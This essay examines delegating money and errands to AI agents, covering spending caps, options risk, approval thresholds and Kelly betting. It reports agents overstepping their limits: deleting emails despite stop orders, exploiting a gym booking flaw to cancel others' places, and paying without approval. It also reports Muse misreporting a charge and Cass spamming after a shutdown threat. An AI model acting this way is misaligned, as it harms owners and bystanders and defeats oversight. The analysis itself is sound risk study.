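In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) gives the most general version of the middle view, that the objective is "maximum safely delegable economic action, not maximum machine discretion". This means developers should try to increase the number of useful things an agent can safely do, without treating autonomy as valuable in itself. An agent saves its owner the work of searching, comparing and paying, but adds the work of setting limits and checking results, so delegation is worthwhile only when it saves more work than it adds.

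By this standard, a single cap on all transactions is crude. An agent that can move $10,000 between Ruth's own savings accounts but can't pay anyone else may be safer than one that can send $500 to a stranger. Ruth could let the agent move any sum between her own accounts, pay her three utilities up to $300 each, and spend $50 a month elsewhere. She would then get most of the interest on her idle cash without exposing all of it to a thief.

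The principle doesn't define "safely", though. Losing $500 would annoy Ruth, but it could leave Owen short of his rent, so they shouldn't necessarily delegate the same things.

A cap covers only part of safe delegation. In a Google DeepMind framework, Tomašev and colleagues list nine parts, according to Wang. The owner has to define the task, choose the agent's resources and tools, set its permissions and watch what it does. She also needs reasons to trust it, a way to check that it finished the job, protection against attacks and a way to undo mistakes. A $500 account limits the agent's resources, Robinhood's short list of tools restricts what it can do with them, and the notifications help the owner keep watch, but none of these undoes a bad trade.

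Under the framework, an agent's permissions should also grow as it earns trust. Ruth might start with a $50 limit and raise it to $200 after three months without a mistake. This is sensible, but a clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if payments were independent and equally risky, 100 correct ones in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 3%. Those payments would also be little guide to how the agent would respond to its first malicious email.

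### How much can a $500 account lose?

Suppose Ruth opens an agent account with $500 on 1 January and limits each trade to $100. On the first of every later month, an automatic transfer tops the balance up to $500. The agent can only buy things outright with the money in the account and sell what it has bought.

She can lose up to $500 in a day despite the $100 limit on each purchase, because the agent can make five bad purchases. It can also lose money by trading too often. The agreement for Robinhood's employee testers allows automated tasks to run as often as every minute. If an agent bought and sold $100 of a cryptocurrency once a minute, and lost 1% each time to the gap between buying and selling prices, it would lose $400 in 6 hours and 40 minutes without exceeding the $100 limit on any trade.

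How Ruth refills the account matters more than the $500 she thinks of as her cap, because the most she can lose in a year is the opening deposit plus all the refills. She could lose $500 in January and another $500 in each of the next 11 months, or $6,000 in total. She could also lose $1,000 in two days if the agent lost the full balance on 31 January and the new refill on 1 February.

| How Ruth funds the account | Largest loss in one day | Largest loss in a year |
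|---|---|---|
| $500 once | $500 | $500 |
| Top-up to $500 each month | $500 | $6,000 |
| Fixed deposit of $500 each month | $6,000, in December | $6,000 |
| Top-up to $500 every day | $500 | $182,500 |

Unlike top-ups, fixed deposits pile up if the agent does nothing until December, and it can then lose all $6,000 at once. Any profit Ruth leaves in the account is also at risk, but the table counts only her deposits.

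A $500 card limit that resets every month allows $6,000 of spending a year without the owner transferring anything. The simplest fix is to require approval for each reset, or to set a lifetime limit so that the account closes after Ruth has put in, say, $1,000. She would then have to look at the results at least once before losing more.

### Borrowing, short positions and options

The table no longer applies if the agent can take on debts or obligations. Suppose a broker lends the agent another $500, and the agent buys $1,000 of one company's shares. If the shares fall 60% overnight, they are worth $400, but the loan is still $500. Ruth has lost her $500 and still owes the broker $100. The employee agreement contains the same warning about trading with borrowed money, which brokers call trading on margin.

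Short selling can cost more. If the agent borrows five shares and sells them for $100 each, it profits only if it can buy them back for less. If the price rises to $300, buying them back costs $1,500 and the agent loses $1,000. The possible loss is unlimited because a share price has no upper limit.

An agent can lose more by selling an option than by buying one. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy shares at a fixed price until a set date. If the agent buys one for $100, it can lose only that $100. If it sells one for $100, it might have to deliver 100 shares at $50 each. If the share price then rose to $80 and the agent didn't own the shares, it would have to buy them for $8,000 and sell them for $5,000, losing $2,900 after counting the $100 it received.

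Robinhood currently blocks the worst of these cases. Finder says agents can place only "long" orders, so they can buy a share, option or cryptocurrency but can't bet against one by selling it short. They also can't combine several options in one order. This restriction is worth keeping because complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment, as Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* warns. Another US broker, Public, has its agents check the available buying power before each order and skip the run if there isn't enough, according to Public's *Agents*.

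Even when a cap holds, letting an agent trade options makes it easier to lose the full amount. A $100 option can expire worthless on the day the agent buys it, while $100 in a broad share fund rarely loses more than a few dollars in a day. An owner who set a $500 cap when her agent could trade only shares should reconsider it when the broker adds a new type of investment.

### Losses outside the account

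The agent's running costs are easy to overlook. Robinhood is offering one of OpenAI's cheaper models free until the end of 2026, but otherwise customers pay for the text their agents process. Executives told Roberts that the cost would be negligible for most transactions, but it might not be for an agent that runs constantly. If each check of the market costs 2 cents and the agent checks every minute, the bill is $28.80 a day, or $864 over 30 days, which is more than the $500 the agent is managing.

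Mavrou reports a much larger case, in which two agents asked each other for clarification for 11 days and ran up more than $47,000 in charges, or about $4,300 a day. The figure comes from Edge & Node, and Mavrou doesn't name the business that paid the bill, so the case is weak evidence of how often this happens. But the mechanism is plausible, and a cap on a trading account wouldn't stop it. The owner needs a second cap with the company that supplies the model, preferably prepaid credit that runs out.

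An agent can also commit its owner to pay more than its card allows. One OpenClaw user claimed on X that the agent had signed them up for a $2,997 course after watching three videos by an entrepreneur. A card with a $500 limit would decline the full payment, but that wouldn't necessarily cancel the contract. If an agent signed up for a year's gym membership at $60 a month, the first payment would go through. Deleting the card would stop the rest, but the owner might still owe the remaining $660. In both cases, who has to pay for the agent's mistake is partly a legal question.

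Robinhood's design protects money better than data. An outside agent can trade only in its own account, but it can read the balances, holdings, order history and account numbers of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. If Ruth kept her $80,000 there, an agent with $500 to spend could reveal the details of all of it. Robinhood says that once the data reaches the AI provider, the provider's terms apply. A safer design would let the customer hide her other accounts from the agent, but the agent then couldn't check whether her whole portfolio was too concentrated in one industry.

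The cap also protects only the owner. Robinhood's employee agreement makes testers responsible for any market manipulation by their agents, even if it is unintended. Ordinary errands can harm other people too. Robinhood suggests using an agent to book a sought-after restaurant, and an agent might reserve tables at six of them for the same evening. If the bookings need no deposit, Ruth loses nothing, but five restaurants each have an empty table.

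## The case for full access, and what happened when people gave it

Some people find even a capped account too restrictive and give an agent full access, which means it can use their real accounts and devices, or a funded wallet, without their approving each action. Most of the public evidence about the results comes from owners of OpenClaw and early users of Meta's Muse.

### Why people give agents full access

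Peter Steinberger built OpenClaw in a weekend because it annoyed him that nobody had made him a proper AI assistant, says the mathematician Hannah Fry, quoted in Twyman's *Why AI Agents Are Either the Best or Worst Thing*. It soon had more than 170,000 stars on GitHub, where developers share code and star projects they like, and some users let it trade for them, according to Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy*.

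The enthusiasts' simplest argument is that an agent that has to ask for approval can sit idle all night while its owner sleeps. Amanda Williamson, an AI director at Deloitte in New Zealand, complained in NZ Herald's *Should you trust an AI agent to buy your shopping* that ten minutes into a research task, an agent might ask whether she wanted the result as a PowerPoint presentation, and then wait for someone to click "yes".

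This is a good reason to let an agent guess about presentations, since a wrong guess does little harm, but a weaker reason to let it send money, since most bills can wait until morning. Williamson also had the opposite problem with another agent, made by Perplexity. She asked it to order the ingredients for a pavlova and assumed it would check with her before paying, but it tried to buy them straight away. The purchase failed only because the card saved at the shop had expired.

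A second argument is that limited permissions rule out the most useful tasks. According to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, the OpenClaw agent finds and installs the tools it needs to reach a goal and tries to work around obstacles. Its owner therefore can't easily predict which permissions a task will require. The experience of Tristan Redman, a BBC journalist who used an agent for a month, gives this argument some support. In the first days, the agent sent him a morning summary of a calendar he could read himself. It became useful when he gave it bigger jobs, such as planning meals, organising online grocery orders, looking for ballet tickets and helping him claim compensation for a delayed flight, according to Adevărul's *Un jurnalist BBC a testat un asistent AI*.

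But these tasks need different permissions, and an owner can grant some without granting the rest. To claim compensation for a flight, an agent needs the booking and an email account, but no power to spend. Veronica Rivera, who researches security at Georgia Tech, compares using an agent to handing someone your keys and a to-do list, and says that both the help and the risk depend on which keys you hand over (reported in the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard*, 2026).

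Enthusiasts also say that people learn by trying. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the developer pashpashpash writes that he kept his agent away from money for weeks until he got bored, because "harmless is boring". The researcher Shea-Blymyer told Goldman (2026) that hobbyists' experiments would teach people a lot about how agents fail before companies rely on them. Yet he thought the average user might want to stay away from OpenClaw for now. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) quotes Steinberger himself as saying of the program and its security, "It's simply not done yet".

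People can learn many of these lessons with less money at risk. A friend of a Scientific American writer planned to give an agent a preloaded card with a $100 limit, which is enough to find out whether it buys the wrong thing. Enthusiasts for full access are right, though, that some failures appear only when an agent works with a large, real account.

Finally, adults may risk their own money. They can bet $50,000 on a horse, so it is hard to see why they shouldn't bet it on an agent. This is the most persuasive of the four arguments, but it holds only if the owner understands the risk and nobody else bears it. According to TechSpot, Steinberger says users should understand the risks, so he accepts at least the first condition.

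### Lobstar Wilde and the $50,000 wallet

The bored developer was Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee. In February 2026 he gave his agent, Lobstar Wilde, a wallet with $50,000, an X account and access to cryptocurrency trading services. He says he told it to be itself and have fun. But Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) says the agent's goal was to turn the $50,000 into $1 million.

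Within hours the agent had thousands of followers. Strangers created a cryptocurrency in its name, gave the agent 5% of the tokens, and arranged for its wallet to receive a fee on every trade. The agent made a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token, sending it to someone who had begged for money on X, and then mocking that person in public.

Pash traces the loss to a chain of small failures.

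1. The agent requested a tool using a name more than 200 characters long, which the model's provider didn't allow.
2. The faulty request stayed in the conversation, so the provider rejected everything Pash sent afterwards. The agent had done nothing for more than six hours when he noticed.
3. Pash tried compaction, but the program needs the model to write the summary, and it couldn't reach the model.
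4. He started a new session. The agent's files survived, including its personality and daily notes. It lost whatever existed only in the conversation, including the fact that it already held a large stock of tokens. The crash also skipped the usual prompt to save important facts.
5. Pash told the agent to catch up by reading its old messages. It rediscovered its habit of giving tokens to beggars, but not the existing holding.
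6. Someone on X asked for 4 solana, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 of its token and checked the balance only afterwards. It saw 52 million tokens, took them all for the new purchase, and sent every one.

Observers who saw only the public transaction proposed a simpler explanation. One of them, quoted by HODL FM, calculated that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 solana, and misplaced the decimal point by three places. Pash's account is more convincing because he could read the agent's records and because his account explains why the agent sent its exact balance. A decimal error would have produced that amount only by coincidence.

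Either way, a separate program that refused transfers above $500 would have prevented the loss if it valued the tokens correctly. Pash had more expertise than almost any customer of a bank or broker. He writes that he knew how sessions and memory worked and still missed the problem, so ordinary owners probably can't understand this risk well enough to accept it.

### How much did the mistake cost?

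Reports of the loss range from about $250,000, in Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, to Pash's $450,000. Le (2026) gives $441,780. All of them give the same number of tokens, so the difference comes from the price. Le says the token later rose from $0.0038 to $0.011. The 52.4 million tokens were worth about $199,000 at the lower price and $577,000 at the higher, so the reported loss could be almost any figure in between, depending on when the tokens were priced.

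All of these figures are also accurate only if someone could have sold the tokens at the quoted price. The recipient sold them within about 15 minutes and received roughly $40,000, according to Finance Magnates, or $50,000, according to Le. There weren't enough buyers, so each sale pushed down the price of the next. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, says he was left with only a few thousand dollars after reinvesting the money and losing most of it.

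Pash's agent would have faced the same shortage of buyers. Selling slowly might have earned more, but a quick sale would have raised closer to $40,000 than $450,000. Even at the lower value, the agent sent a stranger far more than the $320 they had asked for.

### Why the wallet's recovery doesn't justify the decision

By the end of the day, the wallet held more than $300,000, six times what Pash had put in. The mistake had made the agent famous, so people rushed to trade its token, and the wallet received a fee from every trade. That gain doesn't by itself show that giving the agent $50,000 was a good decision.

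But the recovery depended on the publicity. Most owners don't have a cryptocurrency named after their agent, so they would receive no fees to offset the loss if the agent sent their savings to a stranger. Pash couldn't count on a second recovery either, since a similar mistake would be less newsworthy.

One good result is also weak evidence of the odds. Suppose 100 people each give an agent $50,000. One agent makes a $250,000 profit and becomes famous, ten lose everything, and the rest break even. Together, the owners have lost $250,000, but the famous agent may be the only one most people hear about.

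Pash says those days were the most fun he had ever had with AI, and he doesn't argue that the profit proved him right. Fun is the better defence, because someone who can spare $50,000 may reasonably spend it on entertainment. But it doesn't apply to an owner who wants an agent to look after her savings.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw to sort email. It had worked well for weeks on what she called a "toy inbox", so she connected it to her real one. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so.

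The agent deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reported that Yue told it to stop twice, in different words, but it continued. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer to shut it down. Commenters later pointed out that OpenClaw has a built-in stop command, a message containing only the word "stop".

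Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. She called her overconfidence a "rookie mistake" in posts quoted by Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She had also tried to remove every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files, but wasn't sure she had found them all. The lost instruction is the most likely cause, but it may not be the only one.

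Her weeks of success with the test inbox were poor evidence of how the agent would handle her real one, which was larger. Similarly, an agent might handle a new bank account with ten transactions perfectly, then lose its instructions halfway through ten years of statements.

Afterwards the agent apologised and saved a permanent rule to get approval before acting. A saved rule survives compaction, but the agent can still fail to follow it. Yue needed only suggestions, which the agent could have made through an email connection that couldn't delete anything.

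Yue's case also weakens the argument for letting agents work overnight. She was awake and watching, and still lost 200 emails before she could reach the computer. If she had been asleep, the agent could have worked through the whole inbox.

### The gym waiting list

In August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported on a man called Andrew, who worked for an AI company and found booking gym classes a chore. He gave the task to OpenClaw, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude. The agent found a flaw in the gym's software that let it book classes far earlier than the rules allowed.

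Andrew then asked whether it could move him up the waiting list for a class that week. The agent noticed that the system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this on the person at the top of the list, and the cancellation moved Andrew from fourth to third. When he asked the agent to put the person back, it replied that it couldn't, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*. Andrew had it write to the software company about the flaw.

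He had asked whether something was possible, and the agent tested it by doing it. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government security agency, treated the case as an example of "specification gaming", in which an agent achieves the stated goal by a shortcut its user didn't want. ASD (2026) advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to have a person review what they do. ClawBeat's *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit* (2026) reported that when the security company Aikido recreated the booking system, the agent again cancelled other members' reservations in some runs.

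No money was involved, but a similar case with money isn't hard to imagine. An owner might ask whether she could get a better seat at a sold-out concert, and the agent might cancel a stranger's ticket to find out.

### Hannah Fry's agent

Fry and a software engineer, Brendan Maginnis, gave an OpenClaw agent called Cass a bank card and a couple of weeks to show what it could do. Cass started well, finding the right address for a complaint about a pothole in Greenwich and contacting Fry's member of parliament, though it signed Fry's name to the complaint without permission.

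Then they asked it to buy 50 paperclips. It found a good price, but the shop's bot defences blocked the purchase. The agent kept trying, and each attempt sent the entire conversation to the model again, so it ran up more than $100 in fees without buying any paperclips (Claw Times). A limit on the bank card wouldn't have capped these fees. Enthusiasts count it as an advantage that agents keep working overnight, but this makes this kind of bill larger.

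The team also asked Cass to sell novelty mugs. It designed one and opened a shop. When the team threatened to switch it off unless it made a sale by morning, it flooded inboxes and social media with promotions and wrote to the Science Museum. It made no money. In a separate test, it gave its passwords to a stranger. Fry called it a disaster "in a lot of ways", but added that agents were improving quickly.

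### Meta's Muse

Meta built Muse for people who would never install OpenClaw. In September 2026 Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse manage his Facebook Marketplace listings. It agreed to sell his keyboard, gave the buyer his home address and arranged a late evening pickup. When the buyer arrived, Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb was out and knew nothing about the sale. The buyer, who had driven for 30 minutes, left angry, according to TechRadar's *'You gotta never do that again'*.

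Meta first responded that it had investigated similar reports and consistently found that Muse followed instructions and asked for permission correctly (Sood, 2026, *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*). Robb later learned that he had chosen "always allow" when he first connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. He had assumed Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* describes this as a gap between permission for a task and approval of each action within it.

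The permission explains the address, but not what Muse did with another of Robb's items. It suggested to a buyer that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged that this was an error, the Los Angeles Times reported. Robb largely disconnected Muse from his apps, though he said he would consider using it again.

*Meta's Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414* (Brown) describes how a journalist at The Information asked Muse to book two nights at a hotel in Santa Monica. Muse told him that the payment had failed and his card hadn't been charged, but the charge had gone through, and Muse had booked the same stay twice. Hotel staff cancelled one of the bookings, which saved him $408 plus taxes and fees, according to a French summary, Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026).

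Reuters reviewed over two dozen internal Meta posts in which employees described more unwanted behaviour by Muse, as The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent* reported. One employee said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Others said it had made up prices for things people bought, which cost the buyers money. An employee who had never discussed banking with Muse received the balances of two bank and brokerage accounts that weren't his.

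Reuters couldn't determine whether those balances were someone else's or made up. Meta called the cases "isolated incidents" and said many of the apparent leaks were invented text, a problem it had already fixed. If many were invented, the privacy problem is smaller, but an agent that invents bank balances is still poorly suited to deciding what its owner can afford.

### What caused the failures?

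The best-documented cases have three main causes.

| Case | Main cause | Who bore the harm | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobstar Wilde | Lost memory | Owner | A limit on each transfer |
| Yue's inbox | Lost memory | Owner | Email access without the power to delete |
| Keyboard sale | Over-broad permission | Robb and the buyer | Approval before sharing an address |
| Gym waiting list | Misread intent | Another gym member | A booking system that checks who is cancelling |
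| Paperclips | Misread intent | Owner | A limit on spending with the model's supplier |
| Mug promotion | Misread intent | People who received the messages | Approval before contacting strangers |
| Double hotel booking | Unclear | Hotel staff, and nearly the owner | A check for an existing booking before trying again |

Lost memory is the easiest cause to misunderstand, because an agent can lose an instruction or a fact and still work as competently as before. Yue's agent lost an instruction, and Pash's lost track of its token balance. Better notes would have helped in both cases, but only if someone had known in advance what to write down. Pash's agent never recorded the balance because it didn't seem worth saving.

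When permissions are too broad, an agent may stay within its settings and still do more than its owner believes she allowed. Robb's "always allow" is the clearest example. Reuters, working with the messaging service Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group, found another. On Android phones, Muse could read private Signal messages because users had given it permission during set-up to see notifications. Banks send notifications too, so a user might share her transactions with Muse without connecting a bank account.

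Misread intent is harder to fix with settings. Fry wanted paperclips but didn't want to spend $100 on failed attempts, and any human assistant would have known that without being told. The double booking doesn't clearly fall under any of the three causes. Muse may have received a false error message from the payment system or misread a correct one.

These failures also harmed other people, and that is the strongest objection to the argument that adults may risk their own money. Neither the gym member who lost a place nor the people who received Cass's advertisements had agreed to any of this. In October 2026 the testing company Vals AI simulated a similar situation, telling six agents to "try everything" to get a refund for a £350 train ticket after the claims deadline. One, Grok 4.7, sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, including 50 to the office of a member of parliament. Another, Fable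 5.1, told five organisations about the illness of the passenger's mother, according to TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund*.

The instruction encouraged some of this behavior, and Vals AI ran each agent only once. But Opus 5.5 sent just eight messages in 12 simulated weeks under the same instruction, so the choice of model may matter as much as how the instruction is worded.

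A spending cap would have stopped few of the failures in the table. It could have blocked the token transfer, the paperclip fees and perhaps the second hotel room, but the others cost the owner little or no money. All of these failures were accidents, and thieves can cause more failures with malicious add-ons and hostile messages.

### What the stories can't show

Nobody has published a count of the people who gave an agent full access and had no trouble, so readers can learn almost nothing from the stories about how often things go wrong. Suppose 100,000 people give an agent full access and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster each month. About ten disasters would happen a month, enough to keep producing headlines, even though 99.99% of owners had no disaster that month. If the chance were 1 in 100, there would be about a thousand disasters a month, but newspapers might still report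 only ten of them, and a reader couldn't tell the two situations apart.

The available numbers don't solve this. People had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times when Reuters reported on the two dozen posts, but dividing the posts by the downloads would be misleading. Meta employees wrote the posts, many of them in a group set up for reporting problems, and nobody outside Meta knows how many employees were using Muse. OpenClaw's GitHub stars measure interest, and many of the people who starred it may never have run it.

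The people in these stories aren't typical owners either. Fry makes videos and Robb reviews technology for a living. Pash gave his agent more freedom to see what it would do. People with an audience are more likely to publish a strange result, and their followers are more likely to spread it.

The bias can also run the other way. Yue noticed at once that her emails were disappearing, but an owner might never notice that her agent paid $12 too much for a hotel or renewed a subscription she meant to cancel. Small losses like these rarely make the news, but they could cost owners more in total than the disasters do.

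Success stories have the same weakness. Redman's month with an agent included some odd moments, such as advice to protect his leftovers from a visiting friend, but no reported financial loss. Even if one owner in a hundred had a disaster each month, the other 99 would have a month without one.

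## How much risk an agent should take, and who should decide

An owner who doesn't know how often agents lose money can still work out when hers should ask before acting, by roughly guessing how likely it is to be wrong and how much a mistake would cost. Deciding how much risk the agent should take with her savings is harder, because that depends on how she feels about losing money and what she needs the money for.

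### When asking beats acting alone

Suppose an agent is about to make a payment. Five quantities matter.

- p is the chance that the payment is a mistake.
- L is the loss if a mistaken payment goes through.
- b is the benefit if a correct payment goes through.
- q is the chance that the owner catches a mistake when the agent asks her.
- c is the cost of interrupting her.

If the agent acts alone, the average result is (1 − p)b − pL. If it asks, the owner stops a share q of the mistakes, so only the remaining 1 − q cause a loss, but she also bears the cost of the interruption. The average result is then (1 − p)b − p(1 − q)L − c. Subtracting the first expression from the second leaves pqL − c, so asking beats acting alone when

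pqL > c.

Her check is worthwhile only if the average loss it prevents is larger than the cost of interrupting her. The payment's benefit doesn't affect this comparison because she gets it whether or not she checks, assuming she never rejects a correct payment.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake, and asking for approval takes $1 worth of the user's time. If the user catches 90% of mistakes, the agent should ask whenever a mistake would cost more than $1 ÷ (0.01 × 0.9), or about $111. If the user catches only 13.6%, the threshold rises to about $735.

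L is the loss that remains after she has tried to get the money back. Crypto payments are usually harder to reverse than card payments, so the agent should start asking for her approval at smaller amounts when it pays in crypto.

The idea of weighing whether to act or ask goes back to 1999, when Eric Horvitz described a Microsoft program called LookOut in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. LookOut read an email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and either did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Horvitz assigned a value to each possible outcome and had the program take the option with the highest expected value. This produces two probability thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one. Users could also set the thresholds themselves.

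For payments, the confidence thresholds can be very high. If a correct payment is worth $20, a mistake costs $5,000, and the owner catches 90% of mistakes, the agent should act alone only when it is more than 99.98% sure and drop the payment when it is less than about 96% sure. LookOut could act on much weaker evidence because opening a calendar needlessly does almost no harm. Probably no agent can tell 99.98% confidence from 99.8%, so for large payments an owner is better off with a fixed dollar threshold.

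### Why a weak reviewer needs a cap

The $735 threshold seems to suggest that an agent should have more freedom when its owner is bad at checking. But the comparison with acting alone leaves out a third option, which is not to make the payment at all. Since that option is worth zero, asking is worth doing only when

(1 − p)b − p(1 − q)L − c > 0.

Say an agent is about to pay a $140 bill. Paying it correctly saves the owner $20 in time and late fees. A mistake could cost her $5,000, because the agent can reach her whole account. The chance of a mistake is again 1%.

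| Option | Average result if she catches 90% | Average result if she catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | −$30.20 | −$30.20 |
| Ask | +$13.80 | −$24.40 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 |

The weak reviewer's agent loses less money on average by asking her than by acting alone, but it loses money either way, so it should decline the payment and leave the bill to her.

With the same $20 benefit, an agent with a good reviewer should act alone when a mistake would cost up to $111, ask when it would cost between $111 and $18,800, and decline above that. An agent with a weak reviewer should ask only when a mistake would cost between $735 and about $2,180. If the benefit is $5, the agent with the weak reviewer should never ask. It should act alone when a mistake would cost less than $495 and decline otherwise.

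She can also reduce L. If she pays the bill from an account that holds $500, the agent can act alone for an average gain of $14.80, slightly more than the gain when the good reviewer checks the uncapped payment. A cap doesn't help when the payment has to be large, such as a house deposit. In that case she needs a better check, such as a phone call to the recipient, or she should make the payment herself.

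### Where the numbers come from

The chance of error varies a lot with the task. *Bank-World* (2026) tested agents on banking work that required approval for particular payments. Three models, Gemini, Opus and Sol, paid without approval or paid the wrong amount in 41 attempts. In one, Gemini transferred $51,800 when only $43,650 was authorised. These tasks were harder than paying a household bill, so their failure rate doesn't apply to household bills, but a 1% error rate may be too low an estimate for complicated tasks. At 5%, the thresholds for asking fall to $22 and $147. The formula also assumes that an agent that asks will wait for the answer and follow it, which these failures call into question.

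Whether an owner catches an agent's mistake depends partly on whether it causes a visible failure. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects. The participants readily noticed defects that caused visible failures, but often missed silent ones while feeling highly confident. An owner who always notices a declined card, which is a visible failure, may overestimate how well she would catch a silent one, such as a payment to a supplier with nearly the right name.

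The burden of an interruption also varies. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) measures it by how much of a task's reward a user would give up to avoid being interrupted, which depends on how demanding and how justified the question is. If several agents work for one person, each question can also delay the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows that no rule based on each agent separately can always put the questions in the best order. In the paper's simulations, a method that considers the tasks in pairs cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules. The paper's agents can also search for the answer before asking. For example, an agent unsure which account to pay a bill from could look at last month's payment.

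An early mistake can also spoil later steps. If an agent gets the dates of a holiday wrong, the flight, hotel and car bookings will all be wrong too. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, point out that Horvitz's model covers only single decisions. They built a model for deciding when users should check an agent's work during a long task and tested it with 48 people. Checking at intermediate points reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. In the holiday example, L at the first step is the cost of all three bookings, so the agent should confirm the dates before it buys the flight.

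### Why average gain misleads about savings

The rule for asking treats a 1% chance of losing $5,000 as no worse than a certain loss of $50. This is roughly right for Ruth, who has another $80,000. But Owen needs his $5,000 for rent, so an agent that considers only averages is dangerous for him, especially if it bets repeatedly with the same money.

Suppose Owen's agent finds a bet with a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. Each dollar staked returns $1.20 on average, so an agent that maximises average gain stakes everything every time. After ten rounds, Owen's $5,000 would grow to about $31,000 on average (a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or 6.2). But he has money left only if the agent wins all ten rounds, and the chance of that is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The average comes entirely from that outcome, in which he has $5.12 million.

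John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published a well-known answer in 1956. He proposed staking the share of one's money that makes it grow fastest over a long series of bets. If the share is f, a win in a double-or-nothing bet multiplies the money by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. For a double-or-nothing bet with a 60% chance of winning, the long-run growth rate per round is therefore 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f), which is highest at f = 0.2. For any double-or-nothing bet, the best share is twice the chance of winning, minus one, or zero if that chance is 50% or less.

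| Share staked each round | Average after ten rounds | Median after ten rounds | Chance of ending below $5,000 | Chance of losing more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6,095 | $5,812 | 37% | 0.2% |
| 20% (Kelly) | $7,401 | $6,115 | 37% | 5% |
| 50% | $12,969 | $3,560 | 62% | 37% |
| 100% | $30,959 | $0 | 99.4% | 99.4% |

As the stake rises from 20% to 100%, the average outcome keeps improving while the median outcome falls to nothing. An advertisement that quoted only the average return of an agent that stakes so much could be accurate and still attract people who would almost certainly lose everything.

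People don't find the Kelly share by instinct. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people, mostly economics or finance students and young finance professionals, $25 each to bet for half an hour on a coin that came up heads 60% of the time. They could keep up to $250, and steadily betting 10% to 20% of their money would have reached that limit about 95% of the time. Only 21% of the players reached it, 28% went bust, and 18 people bet everything on a single flip. This supports letting an agent choose the size of each bet, since software can easily stick to a fixed percentage. But the players knew the odds, and an agent that trades shares has to estimate them. If it estimates a 60% chance of winning when the true chance is 50%, Kelly's formula gives a stake of 20% on a bet the agent should refuse.

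### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson argued in *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979) that Kelly's rule is not right for everyone. He accepted that, over enough bets, someone who follows it will almost certainly end up richer than someone who follows their own taste for risk. But a strategy can win nearly every time and still do badly in the few cases a particular person cares about most.

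Kelly's formula is best for a person who values each doubling of her money equally, whether from $5,000 to $10,000 or from $50,000 to $100,000. Economists call this logarithmic utility. Haghani and Dewey note that most people tolerate less risk than this. For someone moderately more cautious, whose utility is −1 divided by her wealth, the best stake in the same bet is about 10%. Owen may be right to stake nothing until he has paid the rent, because he has a 37% chance of ending up short whether he stakes 10% or 20%.

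Even over a long horizon, the right amount of risk depends on the investor's attitude to risk. *The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, 2026) shows that for most such attitudes, the best long-run choice depends on very unlikely sequences of good and bad years. A very cautious investor chooses out of fear of ruin, and a bold one out of hope of a fortune. Kelly's rule leaves out both extremes because it is based on the typical sequence.

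Agents can easily repeat a bet, and *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) suggests that caution makes less sense when an agent can take the same kind of gamble many times. For example, many people would refuse a single coin flip that pays $1,000 or costs $750, but would accept a hundred of them. The average gain is $125 a flip (the paper gives $250, apparently by mistake), and the chance of an overall loss after a hundred flips is only about 7%.

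But repeating the bet helps only someone who can cover a run of losses, and Owen can't afford to play a hundred times. Seven losses at the start would cost $5,250, more than he has. Samuelson made a similar point in an earlier essay, *Risk and Uncertainty*, arguing that someone living at bare subsistence might refuse any bet that could lose money, however often she could repeat it.

### Should an agent copy its owner's attitude to risk?

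If no single amount of risk is correct, somebody has to choose one. Clatterbuck and her colleagues, whose work OpenAI funded, compare two models of how an agent should relate to its user. A proxy represents the user and copies her attitude to risk as closely as possible. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer sets or limits the tool's attitude to risk, and the user picks the tool that suits her.

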